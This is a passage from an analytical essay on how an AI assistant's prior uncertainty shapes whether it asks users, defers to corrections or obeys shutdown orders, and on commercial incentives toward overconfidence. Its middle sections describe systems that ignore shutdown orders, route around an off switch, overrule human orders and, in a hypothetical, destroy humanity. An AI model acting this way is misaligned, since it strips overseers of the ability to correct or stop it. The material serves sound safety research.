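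The harm from not asking grows much faster than the breakdown factor. If the assistant stops asking, the user loses about 7 cents per decision on the $2 plan, 73 cents on the $10 plan and $8.23 on the $100 plan. A breakdown factor close to 1 can be fairly harmless, because it may mean the question was barely worth asking. The worrying cases are those with a moderate factor and a large loss.

Every factor in the table is far below the 16-fold widening that Arcanjo and colleagues needed for Swiss travellers. The comparison is rough because the widened ranges described trade-offs, such as money against time, rather than the value of one plan.

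The hotel example gives similar results with a flat prior. Rob's correct prior extends 50 on either side of the average. Rob will stop asking once its prior is 2.7 times too narrow if a question lowers Alice's utility by 1, or 1.3 times too narrow if a question lowers it by 5.

User errors can stop an assistant asking even when asking carries no penalty. In the off-switch game with a noisily rational user, and with the mean and true spread both at 1, the breakdown factor is 1.5 if the user wrongly refuses a plan worth 1 to her one time in 100. It rises to 2 if she does so one time in 3,000.

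A developer can also use the calculation without knowing the true spread. Suppose an assistant has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1/3, and doesn't ask because asking would reduce the payoff by 0.01. It would ask if its spread were 0.58, or 1.7 times as wide. The developer can then consider whether the prior might be too narrow by that much, which is easier to judge than whether it is exactly right.

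### A small chance of a very different user

So far the whole prior has been too narrow, but an assistant might instead be right about nearly everyone and leave out a few people for whom the plan would be terrible. Berger and Berliner (1986) studied this kind of error in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. They mixed a base prior with a small probability ε of some other distribution and examined how much the conclusions could change.

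Suppose that an assistant is sure an action is worth 10 to the user. Its Δ is zero, and it never asks. Now move a probability ε to a user for whom the action is worth −50. The expected gain is 10(1 − ε), and the expected loss is 50ε. Δ is the smaller of the two, so as long as ε is below one-sixth,

Δ = 50ε.

If one user in a hundred is like this, Δ is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question, the assistant should ask whenever ε is above 0.2 percent. The assistant also tolerates more user mistakes. Before the change, any chance of a misleading answer would have stopped it from asking. With ε at 1 percent, it will ask a question that carries no penalty as long as fewer than 4.8 percent of answers are wrong.

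Iskandar proves that moving a probability of ε from one part of a prior to another can change the value of information by at most ε times a constant that depends on the possible gains and losses. In this example the constant is 50, so the contamination has the largest possible effect. A small contamination matters only when the potential harm is large compared with the loss from asking.

Iskandar also proves that if you mix two priors, the value of information is at least as high as the average of its values under the two, and it can be higher than under either. An assistant has no reason to ask if it is sure the action is worth 10, or if it is sure the action is worth −50. If it can't tell which of these confident views is right, its Δ can be as high as 8.3. In a health example from Iskandar, the highest value of information under any of the original priors was £349, but a mixture of them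 reached £514. A developer with several conflicting models of users should therefore mix them, because choosing only the most plausible one removes a reason to ask.

Data can help set ε. If the assistant started with no information about how many people would object, and all n users so far have welcomed the action, the chance that the next one objects is 1/(n + 2). Δ is about 0.5 after 100 users and 0.005 after 10,000. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the assistant should keep asking until about 500 users in a row have agreed.

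But the figure of −50 has no such support, because nobody has objected yet. If the harm could be 5,000, a chance of 1 in 50,000 would justify the same question. A designer who assumes large enough harms could make an assistant ask about almost everything, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident agent will be ineffective.

### Thin and heavy tails

A heavy-tailed prior includes unusual users without anyone having to describe them. Berger lists such priors among the "inherently robust" methods. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, Δ has a simple form. With a positive mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a perfect user,

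Δ = [σ − μ arctan(σ/μ)]/π,

with the angle in radians. At a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/3, this gives 0.0037. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.0001, about 29 times less.

Halving the standard deviation divides this Δ by at most eight, however narrow the prior already is. With a normal prior, each further halving divides Δ by a larger factor than the last. The next table compares the breakdown factors when the mean and the true standard deviation are both 1 and the assistant's prior has the right shape but the wrong width.

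| Cost of asking | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Heavy tails help most when asking is a small burden compared with what is at stake. They make no useful difference when the burden is large, because the decision to ask then depends on fairly common losses near the middle of the distribution.

### Deciding with a set of priors

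An assistant can keep a set of priors instead of one, and choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Suppose Rob can't tell whether the hotel's value to Alice ranges from −40 to +60 or from −60 to +40. Under the second, less favourable range, booking is worth −10, doing nothing is worth 0 and asking is worth 8, before counting the inconvenience of the question. Rob will therefore ask unless that inconvenience exceeds 8.

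A worst-case rule can even value asking more than any prior in the set would. In an example adapted from Iskandar, Rob must choose between a quiet hotel and a central one. The right choice is worth 1 to Alice and the wrong one −1, and Rob's set includes every possible probability that she prefers quiet. Either choice has a worst-case value of −1, while asking guarantees 1, an improvement of 2. Under any single prior, the improvement is at most 1. (If Rob could choose by tossing a coin, it would guarantee an expected value of 0, and asking would again add only 1.)

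Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover, for example, 95 percent of its belief. It then looks for the policy that does best in the worst of these models. If a mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than that worst case, the agent lets the mentor choose.

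Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. In the long run it also does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops deferring. These results assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. The exact calculation is also intractable. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

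This kind of pessimism offers little protection against an overconfident prior, because the agent's own beliefs determine which models it considers. If Rob is sure that the hotel is worth between 0 and 20 to Alice, even assuming the worst case in that range gives Rob no reason to ask.

### When caution leads an assistant to avoid information

Worst-case rules can also discourage asking. Good's theorem on the value of free information doesn't cover agents that keep a set of priors or give special weight to bad outcomes, and Neth notes that such agents may prefer not to learn.

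*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a small example of the problem with sets that also applies to the hotel. Suppose Rob knows that nine in ten people like Alice would gain 10 from the hotel and the tenth would lose 10. Booking then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Rob could first ask whether she is travelling for work, but it doesn't know how her answer relates to whether she would like the hotel, so its set includes every possible relation.

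If she answers yes, the chance that she would like the hotel could be anything from 0 to 1, because perhaps the only people who travel for work are the ones who would hate it. The same is true if she answers no. Either way, the worst-case value of booking is −10, so Rob does nothing and Alice gets 0. Rob can foresee that asking leads to 0 and not asking leads to 8, so Rob won't ask even if asking carries no penalty. Statisticians call this widening of uncertainty after every possible answer *dilation*.

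The problem is that the assistant doesn't know what the answer means. If Rob asked Alice directly whether she wanted the hotel, and she answered accurately, asking would be worth 9. With a perfect user, deferring is at least as good as acting alone under every prior in a set, and therefore in the worst case too. But an assistant is often unsure what a real answer means, especially when it asks indirect questions about a user's habits.

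Rob could avoid the problem by deciding, before it asks, what it will do after each answer. The plan to book whatever she says is still worth 8 in the worst case, so asking does no harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) describes the choice as a game against an adversary who picks the least favourable distribution. According to the paper, the right decision depends on whether the adversary knows the answer before picking.

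An assistant with a special aversion to bad outcomes has a different problem, because even a fairly reliable answer may be wrong. Suppose Alice has a 40 percent chance of gaining 10 from the hotel and a 60 percent chance of losing 10, and 15 percent of her answers are wrong. If Rob asks and follows her answer, she has a 34 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 9 percent chance of losing 10. That is worth 2.5 on average, so a Rob without the special aversion would ask.

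Now let Rob follow a version of risk-weighted expected utility, one of the theories Neth discusses. This Rob starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. The chance of avoiding a loss is 91 percent, and the chance of a gain is 34 percent, so asking is worth

−10 + 0.91² × 10 + 0.34² × 10 = −0.56.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob doesn't ask. If it heard a yes, it would book, because booking would then be worth 2.5 by the same rule. It avoids asking because a mistaken yes would lead it to book a hotel that Alice dislikes. Making an assistant especially averse to harm may therefore make it less likely to consult the user.

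### What sensitivity tests can't find

All of these tests depend on the class of priors the analyst chooses. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, warns that a class such as bell curves of different widths is easy to work with but may be too narrow. Changing the width of a bell curve won't reveal that users fall into two opposed camps. With broader classes, it is hard to decide how large to make them. Robert and Rousseau complain that a Kullback–Leibler distance is too abstract to choose by intuition.

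The tests also can't show how wide the prior should be. A developer may learn that an assistant would start asking if its prior were 1.7 times as wide, but the result would be the same whether the prior is exactly right or 16 times too narrow. The developer can tell these cases apart only with evidence about how much users differ. Kallioinen and colleagues add that a test without warnings doesn't prove that a model is sound, and they advise against adjusting a prior just to make the warnings stop. A company that is too sure about its users may also test too narrow a class of priors, and the result may then be that the assistant needn't ask under any of them.

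## Can a user's corrections repair a wrong prior?

Developers who can't tell in advance that a prior is too narrow may hope that users will reveal the error by objecting. Whether this works depends on how much an objection changes the assistant's beliefs.

Suppose an assistant is about to act and the user orders it to stop. The assistant believes she would stop 99 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones, so by Bayes' rule her order multiplies the odds of harm by 99. If the assistant initially put the probability of harm at 5 percent, the order raises it to about 84 percent. If it started at 0.01 percent, the same order raises it to only about 1 percent. When the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the assistant stops in the first case and carries on in the second.

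If the user's mistakes are independent, repeating the order soon convinces the second assistant too. A second order raises its probability of harm to 49.5 percent, and a third raises it to 99 percent. Each order multiplies the odds of harm by 99, so even a very confident assistant needs only a few more. But an extreme prior can require more orders than any user would give. In the survey example, where a company mistook the standard error of the mean for the spread, the user would have to order a stop 274 times before the assistant thought harm more likely than not.

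### When repeating the order doesn't help

Now suppose the assistant thinks that 1 percent of users have a bias that always makes them wrong about this kind of action, and that everyone else is always right. The first order again raises the probability of harm from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. A second order, or a thousand more, would not change it further, because a biased user would repeat herself just as reliably as an accurate one.

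Even a slight suspicion that the user is biased can keep her corrections from repairing a wrong prior. Suppose the assistant assumes, as before, that her mistakes are independent, but also sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that she would say "stop" to this action whatever it was worth to her. After three orders to stop, a series of independent mistakes is a very unlikely explanation, which leaves harm and bias. The assistant initially thought bias ten times as likely as harm, and her orders can't change that ratio much because both explanations predict them about equally well. The probability it assigns to harm therefore never rises above about 9 percent. With the same suspicion of bias, an assistant that started with a 5 percent probability of harm would reach 98 percent.

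One alignment researcher illustrates the problem with an assistant that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, the assistant concludes that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes and brings her vanilla. Further begging fits this explanation equally well.

To change the assistant's mind, the user needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. If the assistant suspects that she refuses everything, she can approve a few other plans. That won't help if the suspected bias concerns only ice cream, but buying chocolate when nobody is around to impress might.

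### Reading a correction as a signal

An assistant can also learn too little from a correction because it doesn't realise that the user is trying to tell it something. This is what happened in the block-building game described earlier, where a robot that strongly expected the wrong shape would build it whatever the human did. After the first two blocks, the correct shape needs two more on the side, and the wrong shape needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. Someone building the correct shape alone would certainly put the next block on the side, and someone building the wrong shape would do so half the time. If the robot gives the correct shape a probability of b, a block on the side can raise it to at most

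2b / (1 + b).

From 20 percent, it rises to 33 percent, however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove this limit by having the robot assume that the user chooses her moves to inform it. If she had wanted the wrong shape, she would have put her block on top, because only that shape needs one there. A block on the side therefore indicates the correct shape. As the robot assumes she is more rational, its belief in the correct shape approaches certainty from any starting probability above zero. She needs no extra moves to send this signal, since either shape can begin with the block that identifies it.

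The method can fail if the human doesn't know that the robot is reading her moves this way. Someone who wants the other shape might start on the side, and the robot would add a second side block and spoil the shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers worried about this sensitivity, but reply that their robot still responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the result.

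### Possibilities the prior leaves out

If the prior gives a possibility a probability of exactly zero, no correction can raise that probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility predicts the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Statisticians therefore advise against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. They call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

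Rob's narrow hotel prior, which runs from 0 to 20, breaks this rule. Suppose the hotel is actually worth −30 to Alice, and she refuses it. If Rob believes that she never errs, it gives her refusal zero probability, and Bayes' rule is undefined. If Rob believes that she errs mostly when little is at stake, it will infer that the hotel is worth only slightly more than zero to her. Each further refusal moves its estimate closer to zero but never below, so even after a hundred refusals Rob would still rather book the hotel than not.

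Few designers would deliberately put a zero in a prior. A zero is more likely to come from a bug or from a possibility nobody thought of.

### A shutdown order that fails

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of small games in which an error of this kind leads a system to disregard a shutdown order. The system chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to a human, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her, depending on her preferences. She knows her preferences and recommends an option, but the system makes the choice. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and assumes that more than 99 percent of her orders are correct.

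There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers made a sign error in the system's reward function, so that it assigns +54 to the outcome worth −50. The faulty system calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the user recommends. In half of these cases, or 5 percent of the total, she loses 50, which subtracts 2.5 from the game's expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative however well she plays.

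Carey then lets her order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has chosen the risky option but before it does any damage. The faulty system ignores her. It is still unsure which of two sets of preferences she has, but it rates continuing above shutting down under both. Its uncertainty therefore gives it no reason to doubt this wrong conclusion, and it treats her order as one of her rare mistakes.

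If the programmers hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, she can again do well by recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This protection depends on the system reaching the point where she can give the order. When Carey adds a way around that point, the faulty system takes it, and the loss of 50 returns. Rewarding the system heavily for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because the working system then shuts itself down too and the game is worth nothing. Carey also tries setting the reward for shutdown equal to what the system expects to gain from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the system slightly worse off. It fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off, for example because it can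 put the switch's hardware to another use.

According to Carey, a trivial change to the game would make an erroneous prior produce the same failure. The paper doesn't work this out, but the stop-order calculation shows what would happen. Suppose the system has the correct reward function but starts with a probability of only 0.01 percent that the risky option is worth −50 to her. As before, 1 percent of her orders are mistaken. When she recommends the safe option, the probability rises to about 1 percent. The risky option still has an expected value of about 1.5, which is more than 1, so the system takes it. When she then orders a shutdown, the probability rises to 49.5 percent and the system obeys.

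The system would ignore both of the user's orders only if it started with a probability below about 1 in 245,000. But if it attributed both orders to the same standing bias, it would ignore them even if it started at 1 in 10,000. An overconfident prior is therefore easier to correct than a sign error if the system treats her orders as separate evidence and she has time to give more than one.

Carey argues that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function, because it exists for the occasions when everything else has failed. This answers the objection that every safety method fails if somebody implements it wrongly. For uncertainty alone to replace the button, the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all those possibilities is computationally intractable.

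### When should a robot overrule an order?

Carey adapted these games from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which makes the case for a robot that sometimes disobeys. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. Each action has measurable features, and her preferences are weights on those features. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and may take a different action from the one she ordered.

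Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It always obeys a human who never makes mistakes. When the human sometimes makes mistakes, it does better than the obedient robot, because it can use her other orders to recognise those that conflict with her preferences. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her. A human who makes more mistakes gains more from eventually being overruled, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are noisier evidence.

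These results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still eventually gained the full benefit of overruling mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

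The hotel example suggests why. Suppose Rob's model includes price and location but not noise, and Alice turns down a cheap, central hotel on a busy road. Rob must conclude that she dislikes low prices, dislikes central locations, or has made a mistake. If the model included noise, Rob would have a better explanation for her refusal and less reason to overrule her.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. Their robot uses no prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable, an approach called *maximum likelihood*. If such a robot has received only one order, it will obey as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. To test its model, the robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks, for each order separately, whether any set of weights could explain it. If the robot can explain too few of the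 orders, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying permanently.

Rob's model might contain only price and assume that Alice wants it either as low or as high as possible. If she then picks the middle-priced of three hotels, no weight on price can explain her choice, so Rob should suspect that she cares about something else. In the simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders for this check did better than one without it when its model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing.

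If the robot uses maximum likelihood, a wrong estimate of how often the human errs doesn't affect its actions, as long as her mistakes follow the assumed pattern. A Bayesian robot uses that estimate to decide how much weight to give her orders relative to its prior, so a wrong estimate can change what it does. It may also disobey a sensible first order if its prior strongly favors a different action. But a robot without a prior can't draw on population data, which help most when a user has said little.

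The check only detects orders that no preferences could explain, so it would miss a prior that includes all the right features but is too narrow. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot's model predicts her orders perfectly. After the initial period, the robot performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders indefinitely and still pass the check.

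### The problem of fully updated deference

Some researchers think that uncertainty is a poor basis for deference even in an assistant that learns well. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has pressed this objection against Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute and prints an exchange between them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

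1. An assistant lets its user stop it because she knows something about its goal that it doesn't.
2. It can learn what she knows by watching her and asking questions.
3. It will learn more if it keeps running than if she switches it off.
4. Eventually, further evidence won't be worth the effort of getting it. The assistant then has no reason to defer, even if some uncertainty remains.
5. The assistant can foresee this, so it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.
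6. If its conclusions about her preferences are wrong, she will want to stop it when it has no reason to let her.

The off-switch results support the first step, since Δ disappears when the uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the possibility in the third step as a limitation of their model. The fourth follows from the earlier point that an agent that will get no more evidence needs only the average of its beliefs.

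Suppose an AI thinks that people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples, and that the wrong product is worth nothing to them. If it guesses, it expects to achieve half of the possible value, so it should let people switch it off if they would achieve more than half by themselves. But it can do better still by staying on, finding out which they want and then making it.

This sounds harmless when people do want one of the two options. In another version, the AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Asking resolves its uncertainty about the colour, but the AI gives no probability to the possibility that people don't want the paperclips at all.

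### Should an assistant that knows keep deferring?

Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant should defer less once it truly knows what the user wants. An assistant that has booked Alice's travel for ten years doesn't need to ask whether she likes an aisle seat. If she accidentally cancels a non-refundable flight, she may be glad that the assistant didn't obey at once. When a user has a lot at stake, the assistant also has good reason to keep learning for a long time before it does anything irreversible.

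They also argue that the danger comes from a prior that excludes the user's actual preferences, rather than from updating. If the prior includes those preferences and the assistant reasons well about the evidence, it will resist being switched off only when it has good grounds to expect that switching it off would be worse for the user. A prior that excludes the truth would be a problem for most other approaches to alignment too.

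Russell similarly replies in the exchange that an AI could become certain that people want paperclips only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else. He says it should instead start from a weak prior, ask permission and act cautiously as its beliefs converge. If the prior excluded people's exact preferences but included some that were very close, people might still get 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Russell also applies the off-switch result to the AI's decision to stay on and observe. If people might object to that, the AI has a reason to let them decide, and if it is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about.

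Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead an AI to conclusions far from human values, and that acting on them would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, but even that AI wouldn't let anyone stop it, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

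An argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a user's corrections may not repair a wrong prior. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation. To work out what she wants, the AI must still separate her values from her mistakes. A more accurate model of her behaviour doesn't settle this, because even a perfect model would only let the AI imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, the AI needs an account of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning rational apart from random errors, which Christiano considers far too simple.

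The ice-cream problem remains even with unlimited data. "She loves chocolate and says so" and "she loves vanilla and always denies it" can predict the same behaviour, so the assistant's final belief depends on how probable it considered each explanation at the start. In their reply, the defenders therefore assume a learning procedure that arrives at the user's true preferences, and nobody yet knows how to write one for human values in general.

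Christiano accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. An everyday assistant's tasks, such as booking a hotel, are closer to driving, so fully updated deference is a less pressing worry there than a prior that was too narrow from the start.

### Justified and unjustified certainty

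An assistant whose certainty comes from evidence can have the same incentive to defer as one that is equally certain without evidence. In the survey example, 35 reports from Alice that average 1 would reduce the standard deviation of the assistant's beliefs about her from 2 to 1/3, and Δ from 0.40 to 0.0001. A second assistant that has never heard from her, but whose prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/3, has the same Δ. Both assign a 0.13 percent probability to the action harming her.

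The first assistant is right about users who have given reports like Alice's, as long as the errors in those reports are independent. If the reports all date from one unusual week, the assistant has counted much the same evidence 35 times. The second assistant is wrong about new users, because the action would harm 31 percent of them.

Suppose Alice now orders a stop, and 1 percent of her orders are mistaken. Both assistants raise their estimate of the probability of harm to about 12 percent. That estimate is correct for the first assistant, so Alice's order to it was probably a mistake. The second assistant should have raised its estimate to 98 percent.

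A developer couldn't tell the two assistants apart by their current beliefs about Alice, but a record of objections would expose the second, because it expects about 1 percent of new users to order a stop and about 31 percent would. But this test compares predictions with behaviour, so an assistant with a wrong theory of people's mistakes can still pass. If it predicts that 31 percent of vanilla lovers will ask for chocolate out of embarrassment, and 31 percent of its users do ask for chocolate, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and it keeps serving them vanilla.

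## When does it pay a company to understate its assistant's uncertainty?

A company profits from understating its assistant's uncertainty when customers reward confidence and rarely notice the mistakes that follow. In experiments, buyers reward some kinds of confidence but not others. A company that only wants fewer interruptions can make its assistant ask less often without giving it false beliefs. OpenAI and Meta now offer shopping agents that ask for approval before every purchase, which a simple account of corporate incentives would not predict.

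### A company that gains and loses with its users

In a short section of the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer who programs the robot without knowing who the customer will be. The designer knows from market research how a plan's value varies across customers, and each customer will give the robot a noisy indication of what the plan is worth to her. The designer can make the robot less certain by having it expect more noise in that indication. As described earlier, customers got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior.

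The same holds for an assistant that can ask a question when the user loses something by answering. Take a plan that is worth 1 to users on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so that Δ is 0.083 with a perfect user. If the user loses 0.02 by answering, asking is worth 1.063 to her and acting at once is worth 1. An assistant whose prior has a standard deviation of 2/3 estimates Δ at just under 0.02, so it doesn't ask, and she is 0.063 worse off. If she loses 0.1 by answering, acting at once is better. But an assistant whose prior has a standard deviation of 2 estimates Δ at 0.40, so it asks, and she is 0.017 worse off. Only the correct standard deviation gives the right decision however much she loses by answering, so a company that gained and lost exactly as its users do would want its assistant to be well calibrated.

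### When the company loses less from mistakes

Most companies share only part of their users' gains and losses. An unwanted hotel booking falls mainly on the traveller, while an interruption may lose the company a sale. Suppose the company bears a share a of the loss from mistakes and a share b of the cost c of interruptions. The user wants to be asked whenever Δ is larger than c, but the company wants the assistant to ask only when

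aΔ > bc.

If Δ is 0.083 and c is 0.02, a question benefits the user about four times as much as it burdens her. But if b is five times a, the company in effect compares 0.083 with five times c, or 0.1, so it prefers the assistant not to ask.

The company can get this result either by having the assistant treat a question as if it carried a penalty of 0.1 or by narrowing the prior's spread from 1 to 2/3. An observer couldn't tell the two assistants apart from this one decision, because both act without asking. They differ when the user wants to know how risky the plan is or complains afterwards. Suppose her complaint amounts to a report that the plan is worth −2 to her, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The table adds a third assistant, whose prior is even narrower.

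| Assistant | Chance of harm it believes in | Its estimate after the complaint | What it does next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spread of 1, inflated cost of asking | 16% | −0.5 | Drops the plan |
| Spread of 2/3, correct cost | 6.7% | 0.08 | Asks |
| Spread of 1/3, correct cost | 0.13% | 0.7 | Repeats the plan without asking |

The slightly narrow prior does limited damage here because the complaint brings the estimate close to zero, where asking is most valuable. The narrowest prior makes the assistant resist correction, which also hurts the company because it bears its share of the loss from every repeated mistake.

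A company that only wants fewer interruptions should therefore raise the assumed penalty for asking and leave the assistant's beliefs alone. It gains from understating uncertainty only if it benefits from the certainty itself. A company could also adopt a narrow prior by accident, for instance by mistaking the standard error of the mean preference for the spread of preferences across users. It would then have little reason to look for the mistake, because the assistant would already interrupt as rarely as the company would like.

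### What asking does to profits

The shares a and b combine several quantities, which a slightly fuller calculation separates. Suppose that a fraction p of users would refuse a plan if the assistant asked them. The company earns m for each completed action. It loses k for each question, for example because some people abandon the purchase, and gains v per action from the assistant looking certain. If the assistant acts against a user's wishes, the user notices and traces the mistake to the assistant with probability q. Each mistake traced this way costs the company R in refunds, support and lost business.

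By asking, the company gives up m on the fraction p who refuse, and k + v on everyone. By not asking, it loses qR on the fraction p. Asking is therefore more profitable when

qR > m + (k + v)/p.

Suppose that p is 16 percent, asking a question costs the company 20 cents, and a mistake that the user traces costs it $30. If the company earns a $5 commission on each booking, it should have the assistant ask only if users trace more than 21 percent of mistakes. If it earns money only from subscriptions, the threshold is 4 percent. If the subscription company also gains 50 cents per booking when the assistant looks certain, the threshold rises to 15 percent. In this invented example, the threshold depends heavily on how the company makes money. The user's own loss matters to this calculation only if it leads her to demand a refund or leave.

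A lost sale shows up the same day, while an unhappy customer may take months to leave, so a company that judges a change by a two-week trial will count k in full and miss much of R. Something like this has happened with a related fault, *sycophancy*, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they already believe. According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update and attributed the problem partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the fault.

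Liability and better records would give a company less reason to understate its assistant's uncertainty. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that authorising an agent to spend doesn't authorise it to judge. Under a proposal in Fortune (2026), retailers would check each purchase against a signed record of the rule the user approved, then log the agent and the rule. That would raise q for purchases that break an explicit rule, but would do little to raise it for purchases that obey the rule and still aren't what the user wanted.

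### Do buyers reward confidence?

The value of v is an empirical matter, and the best evidence about it concerns human advisers. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, and overconfidence helped them sell. They were more overconfident when they competed with other sellers than when each was paired with a customer, even when the advisers differed in quality. A market with several rival assistants might therefore produce more overconfidence than a monopoly.

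Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers think overconfident advice is common because buyers fail to hold advisers responsible for it. In the terms used above, their explanation is that q is too low.

But buyers don't seem to mind every admission of uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, most were inclined towards the one who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was a confident adviser who added "probably".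 Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that in all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to prefer an adviser's forecast to their own when the adviser's came with a confidence interval.

The two lines of research are compatible if buyers reward a confident manner but are fairly indifferent to how narrow the claim is. A company could then have its assistant state flatly that about one guest in six dislikes this hotel, and lose nothing. That would remove most of the commercial case for understating uncertainty. But these studies used forecasts, and everybody knows that the future is uncertain. A user may be less forgiving of an assistant that admits doubt about her own tastes after she has used it for a year.

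Most of the evidence on AI concerns how an assistant's confidence affects users, not which product they buy. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reviews two experiments and reports that people were more likely to check an answer themselves when it included a phrase like "I'm not sure", and that first-person expressions of doubt reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models are reluctant to express uncertainty and that this reluctance makes people rely on them more. If a company measures success by how often users act on its assistant's suggestions, confident wording will look like an improvement, whether or not anyone intended it. Chat training produces overconfidence on exam questions, but nobody has traced that overconfidence to a commercial decision.

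Cheng and Reshidi give a theoretical reason why well-informed buyers wouldn't remove the incentive. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is in general, but the assistant may be less reliable in the user's field. The user starts with an opinion, and the assistant combines that opinion with its own evidence. A reliable assistant gives its evidence more weight, so its answers tend to be further from what the user expected. A less reliable one can therefore look better informed by exaggerating. They prove that truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, even though the user knows the policy and reasons correctly about it.

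Suppose an assistant as good as advertised would give its own evidence a weight of 0.8, but the real assistant should give it only 0.2. If users never check answers, the paper's formula makes it optimal to report every answer twice as far from the user's opinion as the assistant believes is right. If users check every answer, the optimal report is still 1.38 times as far. When users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, some answers become sycophantic, because agreeing with the user avoids a check.

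This theory is about claims of fact, and it predicts that an assistant will be overconfident in its own fresh evidence. An assistant with an overconfident prior about users does the opposite, giving fresh evidence too little weight. The theory therefore supports the general idea that a company can gain by making its assistant seem better informed than it is, but it gives no particular reason to narrow a prior drawn from population data.

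### Questions can please users and make them check less

A controlled experiment suggests that the profit calculation is sometimes wrong to treat a question as friction. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, a flat or a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed what they said. For the other half, it answered straight away and filled in the preferences at random. One in three of the assistant's answers met all the requirements, and each of the others broke one.

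| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
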